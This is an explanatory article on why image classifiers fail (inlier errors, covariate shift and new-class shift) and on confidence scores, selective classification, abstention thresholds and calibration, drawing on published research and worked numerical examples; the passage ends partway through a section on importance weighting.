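# Three failure sources of image classifiers: inlier errors, covariate shift and new-class shift

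## How an image classifier's errors divide into three kinds

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Researchers have built classifiers that look for cancer in tissue slides, name the animals in wildlife-camera photographs and read house numbers. All of them make mistakes, which come from three sources. Sometimes the picture is much like those the program learned from, but the program still gets it wrong. Sometimes the picture shows a class from the list in a form that the training pictures did not include. Sometimes it shows something that is not on the list, so any answer is wrong.

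Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) named these origins inlier misclassifications (inlier errors, for short), covariate shift and new-class shift in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. They also objected that several research communities want to catch a classifier's errors before anyone relies on them, yet each tests its methods on its own part of the problem.

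### From a picture to a label

Developers choose an image classifier's list of classes before they train it. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines a classifier as a function from a space of inputs to a finite set of labels. To train one, developers show the program many labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The program can answer only with labels from the list unless developers retrain it with a longer one.

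Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, and the last steps of their calculation look much the same. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, split the network into two parts. A feature extractor reduces the picture to a list of numbers, called features (768 of them in ViT-B/16, a common vision model). A final layer then takes a weighted sum of the features for each class, which gives one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

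probability of a class = exp(its logit) ÷ the sum of exp(logit) over all classes

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, called the top class. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, ape and bear, and a picture produces a logit of 2 for ape and 0.5 for bear. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.65, so the classifier gives 82% to ape and 18% to bear. If the ape logit were 4, ape would get 97%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, cite the exponential's fast growth as one reason classifiers often assign high probabilities to wrong answers.

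The class probabilities must also add up to 1. A two-class classifier therefore gives at least 50% to one class whatever the picture shows, and it cannot output "neither".

Developers estimate how well an image classifier will do on new pictures by holding back some labelled pictures as a test set and counting its errors on them. The estimate carries over to real use only if the pictures there come from the same distribution as the training pictures, meaning that each combination of picture and label is as probable as it was in training. Statisticians call such data i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write the condition as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the input and Y its label. Under that condition, and with enough training data, the average error on the sample approaches the error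 on the whole distribution.

The condition fails easily. In an example from Tamang and colleagues, someone who collects handwritten characters may discard the illegible ones, even though some characters are more likely than others to be illegible. The surroundings may also change after training, or objects may appear that belong to none of the listed classes.

### Apes, bears, a meerkat and a house number

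To illustrate the division, Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that has learned to tell apes from bears and now faces eight pictures.

**Inlier errors** occur on pictures drawn from the same distribution as the training data. For example, a classifier may label an ape as a bear even though the training data included similar photographs of that kind of ape. Jaeger and colleagues give three possible reasons. The picture may lack the evidence needed to determine its class, as when a branch hides the animal's face. The model may fit the data poorly. Or the picture may vary in a way that people working on that application do not yet regard as a shift. This last reason makes the category's boundary unclear, and researchers disagree about where ordinary variation ends and outliers begin.

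In **covariate shift**, the pictures look different from the training pictures but still belong to classes the classifier was trained to recognize. One example is blur or noise in a photograph of an ape, which researchers call a corruption. Another is an ape of a breed that was absent from the training pictures. Jaeger and colleagues call the unseen breed a sub-class shift, and they use the same term for changes of setting, such as medical images from a different scanner or hospital, or satellite images from a different season. Tamang and colleagues formally define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation between an input and its correct label, P(Y|X), stays the same. In their example, a classifier trained on dogs sitting in front of grass is given a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", which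 is one of the classifier's existing classes.

A covariate shift is a condition of the input and does not always lead to an error. The ape classifier may well recognise the new breed. Shifts usually lower accuracy, but the effect varies widely in the results that Jaeger and colleagues report. On BREEDS, a benchmark built from the ImageNet photo collection, a convolutional network (an older and still common design) correctly classified 92.7% of familiar test pictures and 63.6% of pictures showing varieties held out of training. On a set of medical images, the same design's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 73.9% under a sub-class shift. But a vision transformer, a newer design, scored 72.8% on familiar wildlife-camera photographs and 74.0% on the shifted ones.

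**New-class shift** occurs when a classifier receives images that belong to none of its training classes. Jaeger and colleagues give two examples for a classifier trained on apes and bears. A meerkat is a near, or semantic, new class because the image is still a photograph of an animal. A house number is a far, or non-semantic, new class, since the context has changed from animals to street signs. In both cases the classifier still returns "ape" or "bear" with some probability. A near new class can be hard to notice because its images may resemble a training class, as a fox does in Tamang and colleagues' example of a classifier of dogs and cats.

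No prediction can be right for a picture from a new class. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) therefore count every prediction the system accepts for such a picture as an error.

### Adding up the errors

The overall error rate is a weighted sum. For each source, multiply its share of all pictures by the error rate on that share:

total error rate = (familiar share × familiar error rate) + (shifted share × shifted error rate) + (new-class share × 1)

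The 1 in the last term records that every prediction on a new class is wrong.

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 pictures, 8,000 are familiar, and the classifier gets 5% of them wrong, or 400 errors. Another 1,500 show known classes under a covariate shift, and it gets 30% of those wrong, or 450 errors. The remaining 500 belong to new classes, and all 500 predictions are wrong. The total is 1,350 errors, a rate of 13.5%, whereas a developer who had tested only on familiar pictures would have expected 5%.

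The three sources contribute roughly equal numbers of errors, although their shares of the batch differ greatly. At these rates, one new-class picture adds as much to the expected total as twenty familiar ones. The balance depends on the mix of pictures. If new classes made up 1% of the batch and familiar pictures 84%, there would be 420 errors from familiar pictures, 450 from covariate shift and 100 from new classes. The new-class share of errors would fall from more than a third to about a tenth. Someone who deploys a classifier rarely knows the mix in advance, which is a good reason to test against more than one source.

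### Preventing errors and detecting the rest

One of the two ways to reduce the number of harmful errors is to make a better classifier, which Jaeger and colleagues call failure prevention. Its usual measure is robustness, meaning accuracy under various shifts. In the invented batch, a more robust network that cut the error rate on shifted pictures from 30% to 10% would remove 300 of the 450 errors on those pictures, but none of the 500 errors on new classes. For those, the developers must either add the new classes to the classifier's list and retrain it, or find a way to keep the predictions from being used.

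The other way is failure detection, which aims to stop wrong predictions from going through and applies to all three sources. It is based on the **failure label**, which is 1 if the classifier's prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The label depends on both the picture and the classifier, since one network may fail on a blurred ape that another gets right. In real use, nobody knows the failure label when the prediction is made, so the system must use a substitute that it can compute. This substitute is a **confidence score**, which is any number attached to a prediction that is meant to be high when the prediction is right and low when it is wrong.

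The system then compares the score with a threshold and outputs the prediction if the score reaches it. Otherwise, the system withholds the prediction and answers "don't know" (Geifman and El-Yaniv's notation), and a person can look at the picture instead. A wrong prediction whose score reaches the threshold is a silent failure, since nothing alerts the user.

The simplest confidence score is the probability of the top class, or **maximum softmax probability** (82% in the ape example above). It requires no extra computation because the classifier has already calculated it. Geifman and El-Yaniv call it softmax response and note that it had been known informally in the neural-network field for years. Hendrycks and Gimpel made it the baseline for later work, and Shin and Kim still treat it as the standard score in October 2026.

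The probability a classifier assigns to its answer is misleading if taken at face value. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that it gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%. When they fed it random noise, the average was 91%. The score is still useful because right answers tend to score higher, and a threshold relies only on that difference.

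Two quantities describe what a given threshold achieves. **Coverage** is the share of pictures whose predictions the system accepts. **Selective risk** is the error rate among the accepted predictions. Suppose that some threshold, applied to the 10,000 pictures, gave these (again invented) results:

| Source | Pictures | Wrong | Accepted | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8,000 | 400 | 7,500 | 150 |
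| Known class, shifted | 1,500 | 450 | 1,000 | 150 |
| New class | 500 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,350 | 8,700 | 500 |

Coverage is 87%, and selective risk is 500 divided by 8,700, or 5.7%, down from 13.5% with no threshold. The system rejects 850 wrong answers and 450 correct ones, so someone must check 1,300 pictures by hand. A higher threshold would usually lower the risk further but leave more pictures to check, so the right setting depends on how harmful an error is compared with the work of checking a picture.

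Researchers often use the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare confidence scores without picking a threshold. With the failure label, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if three right predictions have scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 and two wrong ones have 0.80 and 0.50, there are six pairs of a right and a wrong prediction. The right one scores higher in every pair except 0.60 against 0.80, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. A score that orders predictions at random gets 50%, and one that places every right prediction above every wrong one gets 100%.

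Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 97% for the digit classifier whose errors averaged 86% confidence. They measured 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. All three figures come from ordinary test pictures, so they apply only to inlier errors.

### Who works on which source

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel asked both whether a prediction is wrong and whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper coined the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection". Later research mostly took up one question or the other. Misclassification detection and selective classification dealt with wrong predictions on ordinary test data, while OOD detection concentrated on unseen classes.

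Even the study of unseen classes is split among five related topics that share goals but develop in isolation, according to Yang, Zhou and colleagues in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Of these, open-set recognition is the closest to OOD detection. Both require a system to sort pictures into several known classes and also detect unknown ones (*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, 2024).

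Some robustness researchers specialize in covariate shift, mainly trying to prevent the errors it causes. They have produced many benchmarks with carefully graded changes. A recent one, *CNS-Bench* (2025), increases a change to a picture step by step and records the failure point, the smallest amount of change at which a classifier gets that picture wrong. When Jaeger and colleagues surveyed the field, they found nothing comparable for confidence scores apart from scattered exceptions, such as a study in which Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested uncertainty estimates on corrupted images.

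Uncertainty estimation aims to produce probabilities that show how far to trust a prediction, whatever the cause of the doubt, so in principle it applies to all three failure sources. But Jaeger and colleagues found that researchers in this field, too, test mostly on ordinary data.

According to Li and colleagues, most research still treats OOD detection and the prediction of errors on familiar data as separate problems. But when Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from the different fields in their own benchmark, none beat maximum softmax probability across the whole range of failure sources.

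| Community | Source it mainly works on | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | Inlier errors | Score right predictions above wrong ones |
| Selective classification | Inlier errors, sometimes covariate shift | Decline some cases to lower the error rate on the rest |
| Robustness research | Covariate shift | Prevent errors when known classes look different |
| OOD detection | New-class shift | Recognise inputs from outside the training distribution |
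| Open-set recognition | New-class shift | Classify known classes and reject unknown ones |
| Uncertainty estimation | Several, with most tests on familiar data | Attach meaningful confidence values to predictions |

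## Errors on familiar inputs, and how classifiers learn to abstain

Even accurate classifiers make inlier errors. The network that Geifman and El-Yaniv trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 6.5% of ordinary test pictures, or about one in fifteen. Better training could remove some of these errors, but rarely all of them. In some test sets, a sizable share of the apparent errors are mistakes in the labels.

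### Why familiar pictures still cause errors

Some pictures do not contain enough information to determine the class. Suppose a wildlife camera catches only a patch of dark fur behind leaves, and 70% of such pictures show bears and 30% show apes. The best a classifier can do is answer "bear" every time, which is wrong for 30% of these pictures. A larger network would not reduce this error, which *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls Bayes noise.

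The classes themselves may also overlap. The standard version of ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, including both "missile" and "projectile missile". It also has both "dough" and "bagel", and *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) points out that an unbaked bagel could be either.

Other errors come from the network, which may be too small for the task or may have converged to a poor solution during training. It may also have been trained on too few examples of an unusual variant. Most classes have a long tail of odd members, such as a stove that looks more like a laundry hamper.

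Finally, the reference label may be wrong. One ImageNet photograph is labeled "bee" but shows a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly. If a classifier correctly answers "fly", its answer counts as an error.

### What reviewers found among ImageNet's errors

Vasudevan and colleagues wanted to know how many of a strong classifier's remaining errors were real. They tested a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters whose top prediction matched ImageNet's single official label 89.5% of the time. An earlier team had listed all the labels it considered acceptable for 20,000 of the 50,000 validation images, which researchers use for testing. When any of those labels counted as correct, the model scored 96.3% and made 676 apparent mistakes.

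A panel of five reviewed all of the network's apparent mistakes. In 221 cases no earlier reviewer had judged the network's answer, so each panelist rated it, and the group discussed any disagreement before voting. The panel sided with the network or rejected the official label in 140 of these cases. It then reviewed the remaining 536 mistakes and removed another 158 as correct, unclear or based on a faulty label. That left 378 real mistakes, 44% fewer than on the original list.

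The panel sorted the 378 into four categories:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of two similar classes | 64.0% | A wall clock classified as a sundial |
| Object outside ImageNet's list that resembles a listed class | 14.3% | A chinchilla classified as a hamster |
| Misleading surroundings | 13.8% | A desk with a monitor and mouse classified as a desktop computer, with no computer in view |
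| Unusual member of its class | 7.9% | A stove classified as a hamper |

A standard test set can contain objects that belong to none of the classifier's classes. For example, the chinchilla picture also contained a syringe and was officially labeled as one, but the network's answer described the chinchilla, which has no class of its own.

The panel rated about 41% of the 378 mistakes as major, meaning obviously wrong to someone who understood the classes. The rest were subtler, such as a kuvasz labelled as a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog. On a subset of 1,000 pictures, the network scored 97.8% under the revised labels and the best human labeller scored 97.4%. The human did better on objects (99.0% against 98.1%) and worse on animals and other organisms.

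This review covered only pictures on which a network and the label disagreed, so its authors could not catch a wrong label that the network had reproduced, a limitation they acknowledge.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures. Their seven trained annotators found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the pictures showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. An earlier study, which sent only algorithmically flagged pictures to human reviewers, had estimated that 5.83% of the labels were wrong. The 12% figure may still change a little because a second round of checking was under way at publication. The annotators were not species experts, and they could see the predictions of AI models as they worked.

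The new labels raised the score of EVA-02, the most accurate network that Volkov and colleagues tested, by only 0.05 percentage points. On 4,150 pictures, the original label was wrong and a correct one was available. EVA-02 gave a correct answer on about 1,400 of these, all of which were scored as errors under the old labels. Since its total score barely changed, it must have given the original wrong label on about as many others, which were scored as correct under the old labels. The most likely reason is that the training pictures contain similar labelling mistakes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes a check of those training pictures in which a network's predictions agreed with about 90% of the labels, though nobody reviewed the rest by hand.

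Wrong labels are even more common in test sets made up of pictures other classifiers failed on. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the labels in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong. Correcting for wrong labels that the audit's judges missed raises the estimate to 44% (range 36% to 59%).

The quality of reference labels matters for abstention because researchers use these labels to decide which predictions are failures, then judge confidence scores against those failures. If a classifier reasonably answers "fly" with high confidence but the reference label is different, the test records an error and underrates the confidence score.

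### Chow's rule

If some errors are unavoidable, the classifier needs a rule for when to abstain. The standard rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition and follows from comparing the expected loss from answering with the loss from abstaining.

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing, and a referral to a human cost d. Suppose the true probability of each class, given the picture, is known. Answering with a class that has probability p then has an expected cost of 1 − p. This is lowest for the most probable class, so if the system answers at all, it should choose that one. Referring the picture costs d regardless. The cheaper option is therefore:

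refer if 1 − (top class probability) > d, and otherwise answer

If a referral has a loss of 0.2 and a wrong answer has a loss of 1, the system should accept any prediction with a probability of at least 0.8. For three pictures with top probabilities of 0.97, 0.85 and 0.60, answering the first two and referring the third has an expected loss of 0.03 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.38. Answering all three would have an expected loss of 0.58, and referring all three would have a loss of 0.60.

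Only the ratio of the referral cost to the error cost, d, matters. If an error costs €500 and a referral €20, d is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.96. With two classes, the top probability is at least 0.5, so if d is above 0.5, referrals are never worth their cost and a system that follows the rule makes none.

The derivation assumes true probabilities, but a network supplies only estimates. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to its predictions for a group of pictures, but only 70% of them are right. The rule accepts these predictions at an expected loss of 0.3 each, when the loss from a referral would have been 0.2. If the estimates are too high but still in the right order, developers can use a labelled sample to find the score at which accuracy reaches 80%, and make that the new threshold.

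Scores that rank pictures in the wrong order are harder to fix. Suppose one picture has a reported probability of 0.90 and a true probability of 0.70, while another has a reported probability of 0.85 and a true probability of 0.95. The system should refer the first and answer the second. No threshold on the reported score can do that, because any threshold low enough to accept the second also accepts the first.

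The costs can also be hard to specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to say how bad a needless handover is relative to a crash. They preferred to let the user choose an error rate and then accept as many predictions as possible within that limit. Other researchers fix the coverage and minimise the errors. According to *AbstainGNN* (2026), Franc and Prusa analysed how the cost-based and coverage-based approaches are equivalent.

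### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, finds a confidence threshold for a trained classifier. It takes the classifier, a confidence score, a target error rate, the highest acceptable probability δ that the guarantee fails, and a sample of labelled pictures, which should not come from the classifier's training data. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used about 5,000 held-out pictures and set δ to 0.001.

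The algorithm then runs a binary search:

1. Compute the confidence score of every labelled picture and sort the pictures from lowest to highest.
2. Use the score of the picture in the middle of the list as a trial threshold.
3. Count the pictures that reach the threshold (n) and the wrong predictions among them (e).
4. From n and e, calculate an upper bound on the true error rate among accepted predictions.
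5. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more pictures. If it is not, try a higher one.
6. Repeat, halving the search range each time, then return the last threshold and its bound.

Step 4 is necessary because the error rate on a sample can be low by luck. The algorithm looks for the value b that solves this equation:

sum from j = 0 to e of [C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j)] = δ ÷ k

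C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j pictures out of n, and k is the number of search rounds. The left side is the probability of e or fewer errors among n predictions if the true error rate is b. The solution is therefore the error rate at which a result this good would rarely happen by chance. Dividing by k accounts for the search trying k thresholds on the same pictures, since each trial is another chance to get a good result by luck.

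With 5,000 pictures the search takes 13 rounds, so δ ÷ k is about 0.000077. Suppose a trial threshold accepts 100 pictures and all the predictions are right. The equation reduces to (1 − b)^100 = 0.000077, which gives a bound of 9.0%. With 1,000 accepted pictures and no errors, the bound falls to 0.94%. A strict guarantee takes a lot of labelled data, even for a classifier that makes no errors on the sample.

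Geifman and El-Yaniv used maximum softmax probability as the score and checked the thresholds on separate test pictures:

| Data and network | Target error rate | Coverage on test pictures | Error rate on test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
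| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |

The error rate stayed under the target in every row, but coverage fell. On ImageNet, the classifier had to decline about three quarters of the pictures to reach a 2% error rate.

The proof assumes that the labelled sample and the future pictures are drawn independently from one distribution. If the camera, the hospital or the mix of classes changes, the guarantee no longer applies, and corrupted images can also invalidate it. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error over accepted predictions, so a system with a guaranteed 2% error rate could be wrong much more often on one rare class. Errors are also counted against the labels, including mistaken ones, so on ImageNet the guarantee covers only agreement with ImageNet's labels.

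Later researchers kept the idea of setting the threshold on held-out data. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a work on abstention in language models, lists conformal methods among the successors. These methods use a held-out calibration set to reach a chosen accuracy, and they work with any model whose scores let developers tune a threshold.

### Scores beyond the top probability

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but if wrong predictions are spread throughout the score's ranking, the algorithm can meet a strict target only by rejecting almost every input, and sometimes cannot meet it at all. Research on misclassification detection, which began with Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, therefore came to focus on scores that rank correct predictions above wrong ones more reliably.

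Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) object in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* that the baseline always uses the largest probability, which tends to be high whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by running the network several times, training a second network to produce the score, or changing how the classifier itself is trained.

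**Monte Carlo dropout**, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, runs the same picture through the network many times with dropout left on. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and developers normally turn it off after training. Leaving it on makes each run give a slightly different answer. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's version, the score is the negative of the variance in the top class's probability across runs.

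For example, five runs on one picture might give "bear" probabilities of 0.91, 0.93, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. The variance is 0.0002, so confidence is high. Another picture might give 0.95, 0.60, 0.88, 0.40 and 0.97, with a variance of 0.05. A variance threshold would reject the second picture before the first.

Monte Carlo dropout's extra computation did not improve results in Geifman and El-Yaniv's tests. On both CIFAR datasets, it performed almost identically to the top probability. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, its error rate was more than 20%, compared with 10% for the top probability.

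**ConfidNet**, by Corbière and colleagues, is a second network that learns to predict the true class probability, which is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. If the classifier answers "ape" with 86% and the picture shows an ape, the true class probability is 86%. If the picture shows a bear, it is at most 14%.

The true class probability, which is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class, separates right answers from wrong ones well. If it is above 1/2, no other class can have a higher probability, so the answer must be right. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability, so the answer must be wrong. Only values between 1/K and 1/2 are ambiguous. With ten classes, an answer with a true class probability of 0.40 is right if every other class is lower, but wrong if another class has 0.45.

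The catch is that nobody knows the correct class of a new picture. ConfidNet therefore has to estimate the value from the classifier's features. Training runs in stages:

1. Developers train the classifier as usual and then freeze it.
2. They attach five new layers to its features, which output a number between 0 and 1.
3. They train the new layers on labelled pictures to minimise the squared difference between this number and the true class probability.
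4. They make a copy of the feature extractor and adjust it for the confidence task, while the original goes on producing the class predictions.

Training the second network directly on the failure label would give it few examples of failure to learn from, because a good classifier makes few errors on its training pictures. The true class probability also distinguishes among correct predictions, so one made at 0.55 gets a different target from one made at 0.99. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) suggests that this finer information is why the true class probability works better as a target.

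Corbière and colleagues report that ConfidNet beat the top probability, Monte Carlo dropout and a nearest-neighbour score in every setting they tried, and that the gains were clearest for small networks and simple data. They tested it on image collections ranging from handwritten digits to CIFAR-100, and on one set of road scenes, so the result is weak evidence about large, varied collections or the other failure sources.

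**Deep Gamblers** changes the classifier itself. *Deep Gamblers* (2019) treats each prediction as a bet. For a task with m classes the network has m + 1 outputs, and softmax divides a total of 100% among them. The shares on the m classes are bets, and the last share is money that the gambler keeps in reserve. The bet on the correct class pays out at a fixed reward o, and the other bets are lost. After each picture the gambler has:

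o × (share on the correct class) + (share in reserve)

Training maximises the average logarithm of the amount the gambler ends with. Suppose the reward is 3 and the network puts 50% on ape, 20% on bear and 30% in reserve. If the picture shows an ape, the gambler ends with 3 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8. If it shows a bear, the gambler ends with 3 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9. Putting everything on ape would return 3 for an ape and 0 for a bear, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The reserve therefore helps on pictures where the network cannot tell the classes apart. A lower reward encourages a larger reserve.

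After training, developers can use the reserve as a rejection score. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives another rule, which accepts a prediction if the reward times the largest class share exceeds the reserve. It also notes that when the reserve is zero, the training objective differs from that of an ordinary classifier only by a constant.

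### Why calibration and ranking are independent

A score is calibrated if its values can be read as frequencies: of all predictions with a score of 0.8, 80% are right. A score ranks well if right predictions score higher than wrong ones. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, show with two imaginary models that a score can have either property without the other. For 100 predictions each, the models look like this:

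| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 95 | 40 |
| Score when right | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Score when wrong | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 50% | 100% |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between mean score and accuracy when predictions are grouped by score. Model A's score is always 0.95 and it is right 95% of the time, so its expected calibration error is 0. Model B is always right when its score is 0.60 and always wrong when its score is 0.40. The gap is 0.40 in both groups, so its expected calibration error is 0.40.

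Yet only model B can abstain usefully. With a threshold of 0.5, it answers 40 of the 100 cases and makes no errors. Model A gives every case the same score, so it can only answer all of them, with 5% errors, or none. If the system had to answer every case, model A would be far better.

Chow's rule with a fixed threshold such as 0.8 needs both properties. The guaranteed-risk algorithm does not need calibration, because it sets the threshold from labelled data.

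Recalibration therefore often does not improve abstention. Many methods correct the scores but keep their order, so the system accepts the same predictions at any coverage. Rabanser and Papernot also warn against histogram binning, which assigns one value to a range of scores and so discards the order within that range.

Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a more complicated case. It divides all logits by a number T before softmax, and Corbière and colleagues wrote that this does not affect the ranking. With two classes they are right. With three or more it can, because the top probability depends on all the logits and not just the leading two. Rabanser and Papernot give an example of two pictures with these logits:

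- picture 1: −2, −3, −3
- picture 2: 0, −0.1, −3

At T = 1, the top probabilities are 0.576 for picture 1 and 0.512 for picture 2. At T = 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so picture 2 now ranks higher.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling consistently and greatly improved the AUROC of ImageNet classifiers. Rabanser and Papernot found that it left abstention largely unchanged on CIFAR-100, and they argue that swaps are very rare because the scores of two pictures cross only at isolated temperatures. That argument is too strong, because two scores that have crossed stay in the new order as T moves further, so the number of swaps depends on how many pairs cross anywhere between 1 and the chosen T. More pairs may cross on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than on CIFAR-100, which has 100. Some networks may also improve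 more because their confidence scores are worse to begin with. Cattelan and Silva, in *On selective classification under distribution shift*, start from the observation that many classifiers seem to have a "broken" confidence estimator, and test ways to fix it after training.

### From 523 classifiers to an error budget

Galil and colleagues' 2023 study of 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers is still the widest survey of abstention on familiar images. The networks are now old, but the survey showed that the most accurate classifier is not always the best at abstaining with a confidence threshold. For instance, EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, a small vision transformer, but it could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage because some of its most confident predictions were wrong. The transformer exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

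The best result came from another vision transformer, which reached 99% accuracy on 47% of the pictures and 95% on 80% of them. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv's ResNet-50 reached 95% accuracy on only 49%. The comparison slightly favors the newer network because the 2017 figure came with a guarantee, while the 2023 figure is only a measurement.

Galil and colleagues also looked for training methods that improve the scores. The most effective was knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher network. It improved both ranking and calibration, even when the teacher was much worse at both. Model size had no consistent effect. In one family of networks, larger models ranked better but were less well calibrated, while in another the reverse was true.

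Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 study offers the best recent evidence on why abstention falls short. They compare each classifier with an ideal one that has the same accuracy but accepts all its correct predictions before any wrong ones. If a classifier is right on 90% of pictures, the ideal version makes no errors up to 90% coverage. At 95% coverage it must accept some wrong predictions, so its accuracy falls to 90 ÷ 95, or 94.7%. The selective-classification gap is the difference between the ideal version's accuracy and the real classifier's at the same coverage.

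They derive an upper limit on the gap with five terms:

- **Bayes noise**, from pictures whose correct class is uncertain
- **approximation error**, from a network too limited to find the best answer
- **ranking error**, from a score that puts predictions in the wrong order
- **statistical noise**, from a limited number of test pictures
- **other slack**, mainly from imperfect training and from shifts in the data

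A test of the role of Bayes noise used versions of the CIFAR collections that record how much human labellers disagreed. Abstention worked worse on the pictures with more disagreement. A test of approximation error compared a small convolutional network with two larger ones on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, and the larger networks came closer to the ideal.

To study ranking error, they compared four scores on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed the gap. Self-adaptive training, which revises uncertain labels during training, reduced the gap slightly. A deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities from five networks trained from different random starting values, reduced it most. An ensemble can change the order of predictions because its networks' predictions tend to differ on difficult pictures. It also takes five times as much computation to train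 and run, which is why Geifman and El-Yaniv had ruled out ensembles as impractical in 2017.

The five terms show roughly where a classifier loses accuracy. Their sum is an upper bound on the gap, so it can be larger than the gap itself, and the terms affect each other. For example, a larger network usually improves the ranking as well as the fit. The experiments also used fairly small networks and treated all errors as equally serious, which a hospital would not. Within these limits, the results suggest that a developer whose classifier abstains badly on familiar pictures should try a stronger network or an ensemble before recalibrating the scores. Neither a stronger network nor an ensemble removes the errors that come from ambiguous pictures, and in the same experiments the gap widened as the pictures became less like the training data.

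## Errors on known classes that look different

Covariate shift, the change in appearance that leaves every picture in a known class, has two formal conditions. Let p_train(x) be the probability of a picture x in the training data, p_test(x) its probability in use, and y its correct label. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, write the conditions as:

p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), and p_train(y | x) = p_test(y | x)

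The second condition also covers ambiguous pictures, which keep the same chances for each label.

Suppose a wildlife classifier gets 2% of daylight pictures wrong and 20% of dusk pictures. Its total error rate depends on how many pictures of each kind arrive:

- 95% daylight: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%
- 40% daylight: 0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 20% = 12.8%

A developer who tested the classifier in summer and left it running into winter could see the error rate more than quadruple. The rate rises because the classifier receives more of the kind of picture it handles badly, although it gets no worse at either kind.

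### Where the extra errors come from

Some pictures taken at dusk are harder to classify because they show too little to determine the class. This still fits the definition of covariate shift, because a shift can make ambiguous pictures more common without changing the right answer for any of them.

The training set may also contain too few dusk pictures. Training minimises the average error, and if 95% of the training pictures show daylight, classifying dusk pictures correctly lowers that average only slightly.

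A third cause is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training pictures without being part of the object. Suppose every training bear stood in a forest and every training ape on concrete in a zoo. A network could label all of them correctly from the ground alone, and it would do equally well on test pictures from the same source, but it would classify a bear on concrete in a zoo as an ape.

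### Reweighting the old pictures

If the training data contain at least some pictures of every kind, developers can correct for a change in the mix. The method is called importance weighting, and it gives each picture the weight

w(x) = p_test(x) ÷ p_train(x)

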